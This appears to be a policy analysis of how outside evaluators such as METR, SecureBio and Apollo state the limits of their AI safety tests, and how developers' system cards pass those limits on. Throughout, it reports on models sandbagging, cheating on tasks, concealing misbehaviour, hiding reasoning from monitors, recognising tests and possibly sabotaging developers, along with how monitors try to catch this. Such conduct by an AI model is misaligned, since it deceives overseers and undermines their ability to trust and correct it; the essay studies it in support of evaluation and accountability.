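| Widespread societal use | METR judged what the agents could do, not what happens when millions of people rely on them | Wide use would leave jobs or people's habits unharmed |
| Sabotage inside an AI developer | METR thought this risk worth assessing but could not do so convincingly here | OpenAI's agents could not sabotage its work |

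METR introduced the middle four items on its list of what it did not test with the word "like", so they are examples. METR also did not test for bias or privacy, which the list omits. A reader who took the list as complete would think METR had covered much more than it did.

The test suite includes cybersecurity problems, which METR used, along with the rest, to estimate how long a task the model could complete. METR did not measure how much the model would help a hacker, so including these problems could also mislead a reader into thinking it had tested for cyber misuse.

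METR's argument also depended on facts that only OpenAI had. On 5 November 2025, METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about the model and the company, and five days later it received answers to the most critical parts. METR summarised the answers in a table, matched them to the assumptions they supported, and said it had not independently verified the answers.

OpenAI stated that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that there had been no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its reasoning traces (its chain of thought). If this is true, a reader can treat the traces as useful evidence but can't assume they are complete or honest, because OpenAI ruled out only direct pressure. Other training could have accidentally taught the model to hide such reasoning.

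METR also assumed that the model was not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering with tests. OpenAI supported this rather indirectly, saying that the capabilities METR had measured fitted the trend in training compute, and that it had no particular reason to expect GPT-5's reasoning traces to be less monitorable than METR would assume. A reader can conclude that OpenAI reported no surprises, but not that it had measured how well the new model could sandbag. METR's summary of the statement about traces also refers to GPT-5 rather than the model under test. That may be a slip, or OpenAI may have thought the two models similar enough, but the reader can't tell which.

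OpenAI said that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. A reader can conclude only that OpenAI claimed to know of no way to get far more out of the model. It could still have known of a smaller improvement, and even a fairly modest one would have mattered. Since METR projected exponential growth, a tool that raised the starting time horizon by half would also have raised METR's worst case by half, from 13 hours 25 minutes to just over its 20-hour upper bound. METR's argument did not cover a model beyond that bound, though such a model would not necessarily be dangerous. OpenAI could have had such a tool, honestly thought that a 50% gain was not drastic, and never mentioned it.

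OpenAI also gave assurances that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work and that humans had some oversight of anything security-critical the model did. A reader can take these as OpenAI's account of its arrangements in November 2025, but can't infer from them that the oversight was good enough to catch sabotage or that OpenAI kept these arrangements for later models.

For the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound, METR's table records only that OpenAI shared confidential information. METR had chosen one of these assumptions, a 60-day gap between internal use and release, before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. METR said what it learned later let it make a more confident judgement. Readers may conclude that METR saw something relevant and kept its bound, but they can't assess the information themselves.

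OpenAI may well have answered every question truthfully. METR printed OpenAI's assurances next to its own assumptions, so readers can at least see which part of the argument would fail if an assurance were false.

METR also states in a disclaimer at the top of the report that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. By METR's account, this review did not change its findings, but readers cannot conclude from this that METR would have been free to publish the opposite findings.

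### Finding no danger and not looking for it

METR looked for evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was sandbagging and found none. It did not assess persuasion, and a hurried reader might find that disclaimer reassuring too, though it provides no evidence about the model's persuasion risk.

In its search for sandbagging, METR examined 81 transcripts in which it could see the model's reasoning. It ran a monitor based on GPT-5 on 51 of them. The monitor flagged seven, all of which METR's staff judged to be false alarms. The staff read the other 30 transcripts themselves. On an earlier set of artificial examples, the monitor had caught 79% of the sandbagging.

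Suppose a reader initially sees a 20% chance that the model sandbagged. If the search would catch real sandbagging 79% of the time, and staff weed out false alarms, a clean result should lower that chance to about 5%. If sandbagging is harder to spot and the search would catch it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 15%. METR cautioned that it might not find direct evidence even if the model was sandbagging. There was no search for persuasion, so the reader's estimate of that danger should stay the same.

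Alignment falls between these two cases. METR ran the model ten times in each of three staged scenarios that gave it a chance to let someone die, blackmail someone or leak information. The model did none of these things in any of the 30 runs, but METR listed alignment as not assessed.

That description was right, because ten clean runs of a scenario are consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a model that misbehaves in up to about a quarter of runs. METR also expected such a model to recognise METR's tasks as tests fairly easily. A less careful evaluator could have reported "0 of 30" under a heading about alignment, and many readers would have taken it as a pass.

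An evaluator can also test for a danger without being able to detect it, as happened when SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 protein design tasks that the model often refused. Readers learn little more from that result than from an untested domain. They can judge a finding of no problem much better when the evaluator reports how likely its search was to detect one, as METR did for its monitor.

### What a developer can change or block

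METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol included almost the same note on independence as its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report seven months earlier. OpenAI again had to approve the text. METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about safety or risk. METR also said it had not changed its conclusions or softened its tone in response to the review, and that it could freely publish anything based only on information that was now public.

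OpenAI had the legal right to block METR's conclusions about risk if they depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to interpret the evaluation as robust formal oversight or rely on METR for accountability. It also defended the arrangement, because developers can share technical details more readily if they know the details will stay confidential.

OpenAI's right to block conclusions matters most for the part of the Sol report that outsiders can't check. Once the model is public, anyone can test whether it cheats on software tasks. But METR knew about Sol's concealed misbehaviour inside OpenAI only because the company had shared the incidents, and the company could have stopped METR from publishing conclusions based on them. METR reported no such interference, but readers can't learn about a blocked report from a disclaimer in a published one.

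Anthropic also had a veto over the October 2026 review of its misalignment section. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that there were no redactions, and that they had changed none of their conclusions and made only minor changes to wording, clarity and some of the methodology. They also called their work relatively lightweight, since they had relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Readers can learn more from these details than from a statement that the developer had a veto.

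In November, Anthropic used its redaction rights heavily. METR was allowed to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported a range of 1.3 to 3 times, but readers have little of the evidence behind the estimate.

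Evaluators working with the same company can now have different terms for access and publication. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. METR, in the highest tier, does not need approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. Both organisations could write that Anthropic had reviewed their text before publication, but the statement would indicate much more control by Anthropic in SecureBio's case.

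OpenAI has agreed different terms with Apollo Research for a four-month pilot. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes Apollo's summary of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so OpenAI can't conceal that it has withheld evidence.

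### Working relationships

An evaluator may also soften its findings to stay on good terms with a company. METR commits to mitigating conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence because it takes no money from AI companies, but less well on operational independence because it can't study a company's internal models without the company's consent. According to Reuters, experts are also concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

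METR's record with Anthropic gives some reassurance that an evaluator can criticise a company and still work closely with it. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, and by October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to Anthropic's internal systems. But METR had accepted the report's conclusion, so this doesn't show how Anthropic would treat an evaluator that called one of its models too dangerous to release.

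### Why METR said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude

After people began to describe METR as an auditor, it published a clarification. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its results would affect a release. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

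OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described the limits of the model's outside testing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which METR was then part of, had early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them (train them further on particular tasks). It never had the version that OpenAI released, which could take in longer inputs and was better at solving problems. Weakness in these areas had helped to limit the earlier versions. According to the card, ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anybody could reliably judge the model's dangerous new capabilities. A reader could conclude that ARC had tried some methods on a related model, but not that an outside body had cleared GPT-4.

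METR now gets far more access, but the word "audit" may still be too strong. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about auditing and verifying too early. She argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control.

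Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, in which developers make safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI has four such claims, including one that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. This addresses Cotra's complaint about the lack of clear claims but not her complaint about methods, because an evaluator could examine a precise claim and still have no reliable way to tell whether it was true.

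### Do disclaimers help?

The most obvious reason for disclaimers is accuracy. Without the exclusions, METR's finding of low risk from two precursors would look like a finding that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was safe, a claim METR had no evidence for.

Disclaimers can also prompt further work. METR left sabotage out in November 2025 but returned to it when reviewing Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It had thought a convincing assessment might require working more closely with the developer, and other researchers have since argued for deeper access in general. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. It recommends that embedded evaluators cover at least internal monitoring, security controls and permissions, and alignment.

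In the case of sabotage, though, METR largely filled the gap it had disclosed. Cases in which one organisation tested for a risk because another had left it out are harder to find. An organisation may read that nobody tested for persuasion and still lack the staff or model access to do so.

A critic might go further and say that disclaimers excuse narrow work. It takes a minute to write an exclusion and sometimes months to build a test, so an evaluator could repeat the same accurate exclusion in every report while the risk went untested. METR left alignment out of both its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Sol reports, but it explained why in the Sol report and had assessed alignment at length in its Frontier Risk Report the month before. The criticism would be fairer if an evaluator had skipped a test it could easily have done well, but none of the examples here clearly fits that description.

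There is more reason to worry that people don't read disclaimers. OpenAI's system card stated the limits of ARC's work plainly, and METR still had to correct the impression that it was an auditor. MIT Technology Review found that people often misinterpreted METR's time-horizon chart because the measures behind it are complex, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, predicted that METR's six-person team at Anthropic would leave some things unreviewed and that press releases would never mention them. He said he had seen people treat security audits of large organisations as assurance about the whole organisation, even though the auditors had only had time to reach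 some areas.

These are anecdotes, and Krell was reacting quickly to the news, but they suggest that where a disclaimer appears matters. METR put its exclusions in the introduction and the need for OpenAI's approval at the top. But it put OpenAI's legal right to block conclusions in a footnote, even though readers most need to know this to judge METR's independence.

### What a useful disclaimer contains

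Most disclaimers name what the evaluator omitted. A reader deciding how far to rely on the report needs three more pieces of information.

Readers need to know why an evaluator left a risk untested. If it skipped the risk because it thought the risk was small, the omission is weak evidence that the risk is small, but if it had no biologist, the omission is evidence only about the evaluator. Readers also need to know how much the omission matters to the conclusion. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 is a good example. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The same argument would therefore be weaker for an unreleased model.

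Finally, the evaluator should name anyone it knows to be testing what it left out. An evaluator with specialists in cyberattacks and loss of control but no biologist could write: "We did not test for biological misuse, because we have no biologist. This does not affect our findings on cyberattacks and loss of control, but those findings do not show that the model is safe to release. Another evaluator told us it tested an earlier version for biological risks. We know of no independent test of the final version for these risks."

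None of the examples fully meets this standard:

| Disclaimer | What was omitted or limited | Why | How much it matters | Who else is testing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: misuse, weapons, persuasion and societal use | Yes | Only by implication, from its focus on takeover | Barely; it mentions other possible paths to risk | No |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol: alignment | Yes | Yes; capability limits the risk more for now | Yes; it expects alignment to matter more later | No |
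| SecureBio, GPT-5.5: safeguards | Yes | No; it says only that jailbreaking was not a focus | Yes; a highly motivated user might get round them | No |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: OpenAI's assurances | Yes, in a table | It does not explain why it left them unverified | Partly; it matches them to its assumptions | No |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol: time horizon | Yes | Yes; the model cheated | Yes; it gives three estimates and the other evidence it used | Only OpenAI's own benchmark scores |
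| Jurkovic and colleagues: Anthropic's veto | Yes | Partly; the work began before Anthropic announced its new terms | Yes; there were no redactions or changed conclusions | No, though they expect different terms in future |
| METR, GPT-4 and Claude: not an audit | Yes | Yes; secrecy, limited access and no formal role | Yes; the work was not meaningful oversight | No, though it welcomes other evaluators |

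METR's disclaimer on sabotage in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report is more informative than the one on misuse and weapons. METR gave its reasons, said that undetected sabotage could make takeover risk harder to reduce later, and pointed to its own earlier work on the subject. That work was about other models, so readers still did not know whether anyone had assessed this one.

The weakness in the last column is understandable, because evaluators work under confidentiality agreements and may not know who else has the model, or may not be free to say. They could still write that they know of no other test, and update the report after release. A month after METR's Sol report, Apollo Research listed its own evaluation of the model, which covered scheming and sabotage. One more sentence in METR's report would have directed readers to some of the alignment evidence it lacked.

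Evaluators should also put each limit next to the claim it affects, so that someone who reads only one page still sees the warnings that apply to it. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers tried to mark every place where non-public evidence had informed their conclusions.

The developer can most easily fill in the last column, because it knows every evaluator it has given access. When OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, it named a subject for each, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. From such a list, a reader can quickly see that this first round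 of assessments concentrates on alignment and safeguards, and that none of the four assessors has biological weapons as its subject.

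## Do developers' reports pass on the evaluators' limits?

Many people read about an evaluator's findings only in the developer's system card, where the company under test decides how many of the evaluator's warnings to repeat. In the cases below, OpenAI and Anthropic usually passed on an evaluator's doubts about its own results, but they were less careful to report what it had not tested and what it had accepted without checking.

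### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a separate passage on METR's tests and describes them fairly. It defines both of METR's threat models in almost the same words as METR, reports the wide range around the time-horizon estimate, and keeps the caveat that a break in the trend could change the conclusion. It also discloses that METR had reasoning traces for only some assessments. METR might not have made full use of compaction, which lets the model keep working after it fills its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once).

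OpenAI's card did not repeat METR's list of the risks METR had not assessed, and it handled OpenAI's assurances to METR badly. METR had not verified these assurances, but the card presented them as one of three grounds for METR's conclusion. It added that OpenAI had "confirmed" that the results were in line with expectations and that METR was missing no key information. METR had taken OpenAI's word on these points, but a reader could think the two had reached the same view separately.

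OpenAI also made METR's finding on sandbagging sound firmer than it was by leaving out METR's doubts. METR thought it unlikely that the model had significantly misled it, but called its evidence weak and said it was less confident than it would like to be.

The statement that the work "spanned 2 weeks" needs care, because METR collected its results on the final version in less than half that time. It began work on 4 November 2025 but collected those results only after learning of the possible bug on 12 November.

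However, the card also described closely related work by another evaluator, which METR's report did not. METR had left out sabotage inside an AI developer, but OpenAI reported that Apollo Research had tested the same model for deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo thought the model was probably not capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming, though its tests could not establish what agents might get away with inside OpenAI.

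### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI published a preview card for GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, the same day as METR's post on Sol, and promised a fuller one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. Its passage on METR first links to METR's report and states that the summary is OpenAI's own. The summary includes the unusually high rate of cheating and METR's view that the time horizon was not a robust measurement.

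The developer's report left out all three of METR's estimates. This is defensible, since METR trusted none of them, but the report could have briefly given their range. Readers could take "not robust" to mean an error of 20%, when METR's highest estimate was more than 20 times its lowest.

In the same paragraph, OpenAI suggested that the cheating might reflect better instruction following and training meant to make the model more persistent. Persistence is a plausible explanation, but better instruction following is an odd one for breaking a task's rules. METR itself thought that prompts and the wording of tasks could affect the rate of cheating. OpenAI marked its explanation as its own, but readers can easily miss that in a summary of someone else's report.

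OpenAI also misdescribed the basis for METR's conclusion that Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D. According to the card, METR considered other evaluation results and reports of incidents, but METR had relied on benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and did not cite the incidents as support.

The card's summary does not mention that METR focused on capability rather than alignment, or that its access included the model's raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, one without refusal training or outside filters. But OpenAI also left out findings in its favour. METR believed that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, and was reassured that OpenAI had caught and shared the incidents. The omissions therefore look more like careless summarising than an attempt to hide bad news. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*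 credited OpenAI for describing the cheating and other misbehaviour in its own card.

OpenAI passed on more limits from AISI. It told readers that AISI had tested few sabotage scenarios, that the model sometimes detected that it was being tested, and that AISI had seen the full reasoning of Sol but not of the older models it was compared with. It also repeated AISI's warning that its simulated networks were much simpler and smaller than real ones.

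OpenAI's account of SecureBio's work describes the evaluator's access well, listing two pre-release checkpoints and a railfree version, all with the biological content filters off. It also includes the unwelcome conclusion that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience.

That passage leaves out two of SecureBio's results. In protein design, Sol did better than any other model on every task it would attempt, but it refused the highest-level planning steps, so SecureBio could not measure its planning ability there. The other result is from a safeguards test run after the limited release in June. Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts in that test, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The best models refuse over 90%. OpenAI may not have had this figure by 9 July.

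A card can also leave readers unsure who tested the model. The contents list of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card has separate entries for CAISI's work on biology and cybersecurity. The GPT-5.6 card has no such sections, although OpenAI said it had previewed the models' capabilities to the US government. CAISI may have tested Sol without publishing anything, or may not have tested the model.

### Two examples from Anthropic

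A developer can report that an evaluator failed to reach a conclusion, as Anthropic did in its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. The card has sections on testing by AISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. In the passage on Apollo, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had been unable to assess the model's alignment properly.

The summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is much less informative. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 remained well below the level of its human engineers and on the expected trend, and added that METR's testing was "consistent with this conclusion". That would be true whether METR had measured the model thoroughly and agreed, or had run a few tests and found nothing that contradicted Anthropic.

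The table records what the developer wrote about each evaluation. All four accounts name the evaluator.

| Evaluation | Domains tested | Exclusions | Access | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | AI R&D automation and rogue replication, both defined | Not repeated | Two weeks, some reasoning traces, background information | None reported |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Software tasks and AI R&D | No mention that METR's tests focused on capability, not alignment | Only the results and incidents that OpenAI shared | OpenAI explains the cheating in its own way |
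| SecureBio, GPT-5.6 Sol | Biological knowledge and agent tasks | No mention of the planning steps the model refused | Two checkpoints and a railfree version, filters off | None reported |
| METR, Mythos 5 (card's summary only) | AI R&D | None given | Not described | None reported |

### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

These comparisons depend on someone's judgement of what matters. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist that makes such judgements more consistent. They work at METR, SecureBio, the research organisation GovAI, Stanford and elsewhere, and consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies. STREAM covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers can use it to write reports, and outsiders to grade them.

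| Category | What the report should include |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, the scores that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and an example question with its answer |
| Test construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how the grading criteria were written, and who or what applied them |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and how testers tried to get the best performance |
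| Performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people scored and how the testers recruited them, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and the evidence for it, what would prove it wrong, predictions, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and notable disagreements |

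The checklist has 28 criteria, but normally no more than 23 apply to one test because some are alternatives. For example, a test graded by people has different criteria from one graded by a model. A grader marks a report on each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. A report partially satisfies a criterion if it contains every element that STREAM lists as the minimum, and fully satisfies it if it also contains all or most of a longer list. Graders apply the first five categories to each test and the last one to the report as a whole.

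McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave out details that would help an attacker, show them instead to an independent body such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The developer can then still get credit for the criterion.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not of the tests. A developer could describe a poor quiz perfectly and score well. STREAM also has no criterion for reporting which risks went untested, so a report could meet every criterion without mentioning that nobody had examined persuasion. It does cover many limits within a test, and its criteria on elicitation and disagreement would have revealed some of the omissions described above if they had applied to METR's work.

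Even the requirement to name the exact model version is useful. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gives GPT-5.5's score on SecureBio's World-Class Bio questions as 59.7%, but SecureBio had measured 53.2% on a GPT-5.5 checkpoint in April. A different checkpoint or different supporting software might account for the gap, but OpenAI doesn't explain it in its summary. The gap is more than half of the improvement that OpenAI reports for Sol in the card.

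### How three reports from 2025 scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers companies that had committed to testing for chemical and biological risks and whose reports had enough detail to grade, so the sample comes from the better end of the industry.

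For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the report separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, mostly by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. Before finalising the grades, they sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered the teams' objections. The procedure was careful, but all three researchers had helped to write STREAM and may have understood its intended meaning better than an ordinary grader would.

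No report did especially well. The o3 report at least partially satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The Claude 4 report's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19.

The reports look better if each criterion is judged by the best example from any of them. Eight of the 23 criteria were then fully met and another eight partly met. Reed and colleagues concluded that the developers could improve a good deal just by copying each other. No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described how testers had tried to get the best performance from the model, or named a concrete result that would have shown its conclusion to be wrong.

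Two of their cases show how missing context can change how readers interpret a score. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. One of these comparisons favored the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

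The other case involves SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so a reader of the o3 report would have thought that the new model was no better at virology than the old one. In the version that SecureBio recommends, where the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI was hardly negligent, since it had stated which format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report.

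These grades cover reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so they are weak evidence of how developers report now. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6 contains several of the details that STREAM asks for. For one laboratory troubleshooting test, it gives the number of questions (156), the number of comparison experts (12) and the threshold, an 80th-percentile expert's score (36.4%). Sol scored 48%. For a test of protein binding, OpenAI set a threshold of 30% after surveying 20 experts, and Sol scored 7.6%. These examples are encouraging, but judging the card's reporting overall would require grading all of it.

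### AEF-1, a standard for evaluators

STREAM mainly covers what developers publish, while AEF-1, to which METR contributed, applies to the outside evaluators. AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. In *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce announced the network's launch and promised the release of a new standard for independent evaluations.

In its report on Sol, SecureBio said it aims to follow the Forum's guidelines for transparent independent assessments. It disclosed that OpenAI had suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, and that SecureBio had kept control of its own methods, which its full report describes in detail. Readers of a system card need to know this because a developer that chose the methods could also steer the result. But saying it "aims to follow" the guidelines is weaker than saying it complies with them,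 and SecureBio did not name anyone who checks its compliance.

A standard for evaluators also can't require developers to repeat what the evaluators disclose. SecureBio could follow the guidelines fully, and OpenAI could still cut the relevant sentence from its summary.

Secrecy is rarely a good reason to leave out an evaluator's limits. The AI Security Institute describes a piece in which its Canadian counterpart argues for stating an evaluation's purpose and methods clearly while withholding material such as weapons data, cyber datasets and ways around safeguards. A developer can report that an evaluator did not test for persuasion, or did not verify a company's statement, without revealing any such material.

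### When a link is enough

OpenAI could fairly reply that a system card is a summary, and that both of its cards pointed readers to METR's full report. The GPT-5.6 card has at least eight sections on outside testing, and few people would read a card that included every caveat from every evaluator.

A link is enough if readers who never open it would still understand the finding correctly. OpenAI could therefore rely on a link for most of the exclusions in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It put the passage under AI self-improvement and named the two threat models, so readers should not have concluded that METR had cleared the model for persuasion or biological weapons.

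OpenAI wrote in the card that METR did not think sabotage had significantly affected its results. METR had looked for sabotage of its own evaluation but had expressly decided not to assess sabotage of OpenAI's work. This exclusion belonged in the card, because someone who read only the card could easily confuse the two kinds of sabotage. The warning that METR had not verified OpenAI's assurances also belonged there, because OpenAI was presenting those assurances as support for the finding.

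The same reasoning applies to Sol. OpenAI mentioned incident reports in its summary of METR's work, which could suggest that METR had judged the model's behaviour and found it acceptable. One sentence on what METR had tested would have prevented that impression. SecureBio's refusal result also matters, because OpenAI based its decision to release the model partly on the model's safeguards. If the result arrived too late for the July card, OpenAI could have added it in an update.

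It is less clear whether the card should disclose OpenAI's right to approve METR's text. Readers of the card already know that OpenAI wrote the summary, but the summary is persuasive mainly because METR is an outsider, so the approval right is worth mentioning briefly.

The wording around a link also matters. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, OpenAI told readers that METR's report contained more about robustness checks and "other qualitative impressions". Few readers would guess from this that the report also listed untested risks. OpenAI could have told them by adding "and what METR did not assess".

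A link should also identify the version the evaluator examined. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 twice, first the version of 11 February 2026 and then a document it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March document in content, though not necessarily in wording, and said it would revise its review if further changes materially affected its opinions. Each review has an appendix explaining how the two differ. Without this information, a reader could follow a link from the updated report to the February review and credit METR with approving text it had not yet seen.

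## Which risks are left without adequate independent testing?

If neither an evaluator's report nor the developer's system card mentions a risk, readers can't tell whether nobody tested for it, somebody tested briefly, or a government tested thoroughly and kept the results secret. Such a secret test may still protect the public, but outsiders can't check it.

Outside testing is scarce. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study, traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 frontier system cards and classifies 68% as internal. Developers tend to use the same few outside evaluators, so a risk that none of them tests probably goes untested across much of the industry. The study relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it would miss tests that governments run privately.

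### Social harms

Security institutes and loss-of-control specialists do little work on bias, privacy or the environmental impact of AI. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined who evaluates AI on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

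Between July and October 2025, the researchers collected 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Third parties alone produced 211 of the later sources. The researchers scored each source from 0 to 3 on how fully it reported an evaluation, giving 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. They also held 10 interviews with people at companies and non-profits that develop models.

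Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and third-party evaluations 2.64, and third parties scored higher on all seven subjects. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers found their sources. They included a developer's report because it accompanied a model release, whether or not it discussed bias. They found third-party papers by searching for work on bias and the other subjects, so a paper would rarely score 0 on the subject it was about. The scores also measure reporting, so a badly designed test could score 3 if its makers described it well.

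Still, the interviews support the finding that developers neglect these subjects. One company developer said bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, the company played it down. Another said companies didn't report environmental effects because they didn't want to look bad. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Environmental reporting fell from an average of 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.27 for those released three years later. Developers had already shown that they could report these effects, so technical difficulty is a poor explanation for the fall.

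Much of the published independent testing for bias, sensitive content and unequal performance is detailed. But it mostly comes from researchers who get the model after release, when the developer has already decided it is fit for the public. AISI might have tested for bias earlier, but a minister ruled that out.

Some of the other subjects can't be tested from outside. Anyone can prompt a released model and look for stereotypes in its answers, but prompting won't reveal how many people labelled its training data, in which countries, or what they earned. Only the developer can say with authority where the data came from, what the model cost and what infrastructure it used. Even the developer may struggle to work out the environmental effect, because it depends partly on where the data centre is. One interviewee said that some providers of computing power wouldn't disclose even a data centre's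 zip code.

The working conditions of labellers and moderators receive the least independent scrutiny. Only 8% of developers' release reports mentioned them, and third parties had published almost nothing about them. More evaluators would not help much unless developers disclosed the facts. One interviewee said that companies often run evaluations only when doing so supports sales, affects business results or satisfies a regulator, and more work by outside testers would not change that.

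Influence on people and the effects of widespread use get a little more attention, mostly from the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Updates on AISI's work* page lists a June 2026 benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech. It also lists a study of how the wording of a question affects sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and a pilot study of productivity at work. These look like separate research projects rather than checks that AISI runs on every new model. A much more persuasive model could therefore reach the public before anyone had measured its persuasiveness.

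The public mostly lacks results from tests of weapons risks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives combined results on chemistry and biology, but it covers only models released up to October 2025. For many later models, SecureBio provides the most detailed public evidence on biology. AISI withholds much of its work in this area, so the lack of newer published results doesn't show that it has stopped testing.

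New government effort may also go to areas that are already tested more than most. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had settled a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. AISI, CAISI and Irregular have all published work on hacking.

### Alignment tests need the developer's records

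Apollo Research and AISI have published tests of propensity, and METR has moved towards alignment since 2025, but this is much too little testing to establish that a model is aligned. In the summer of 2026, some of the most serious misbehaviour yet seen came to light during tests of hacking ability, which weren't designed to look for it. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a hacking task with no permitted solution.

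*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes problems in Anthropic's training that an evaluator would miss if it saw only the finished model. Outside evaluators usually have only that access, so they start from a worse position than Anthropic did.

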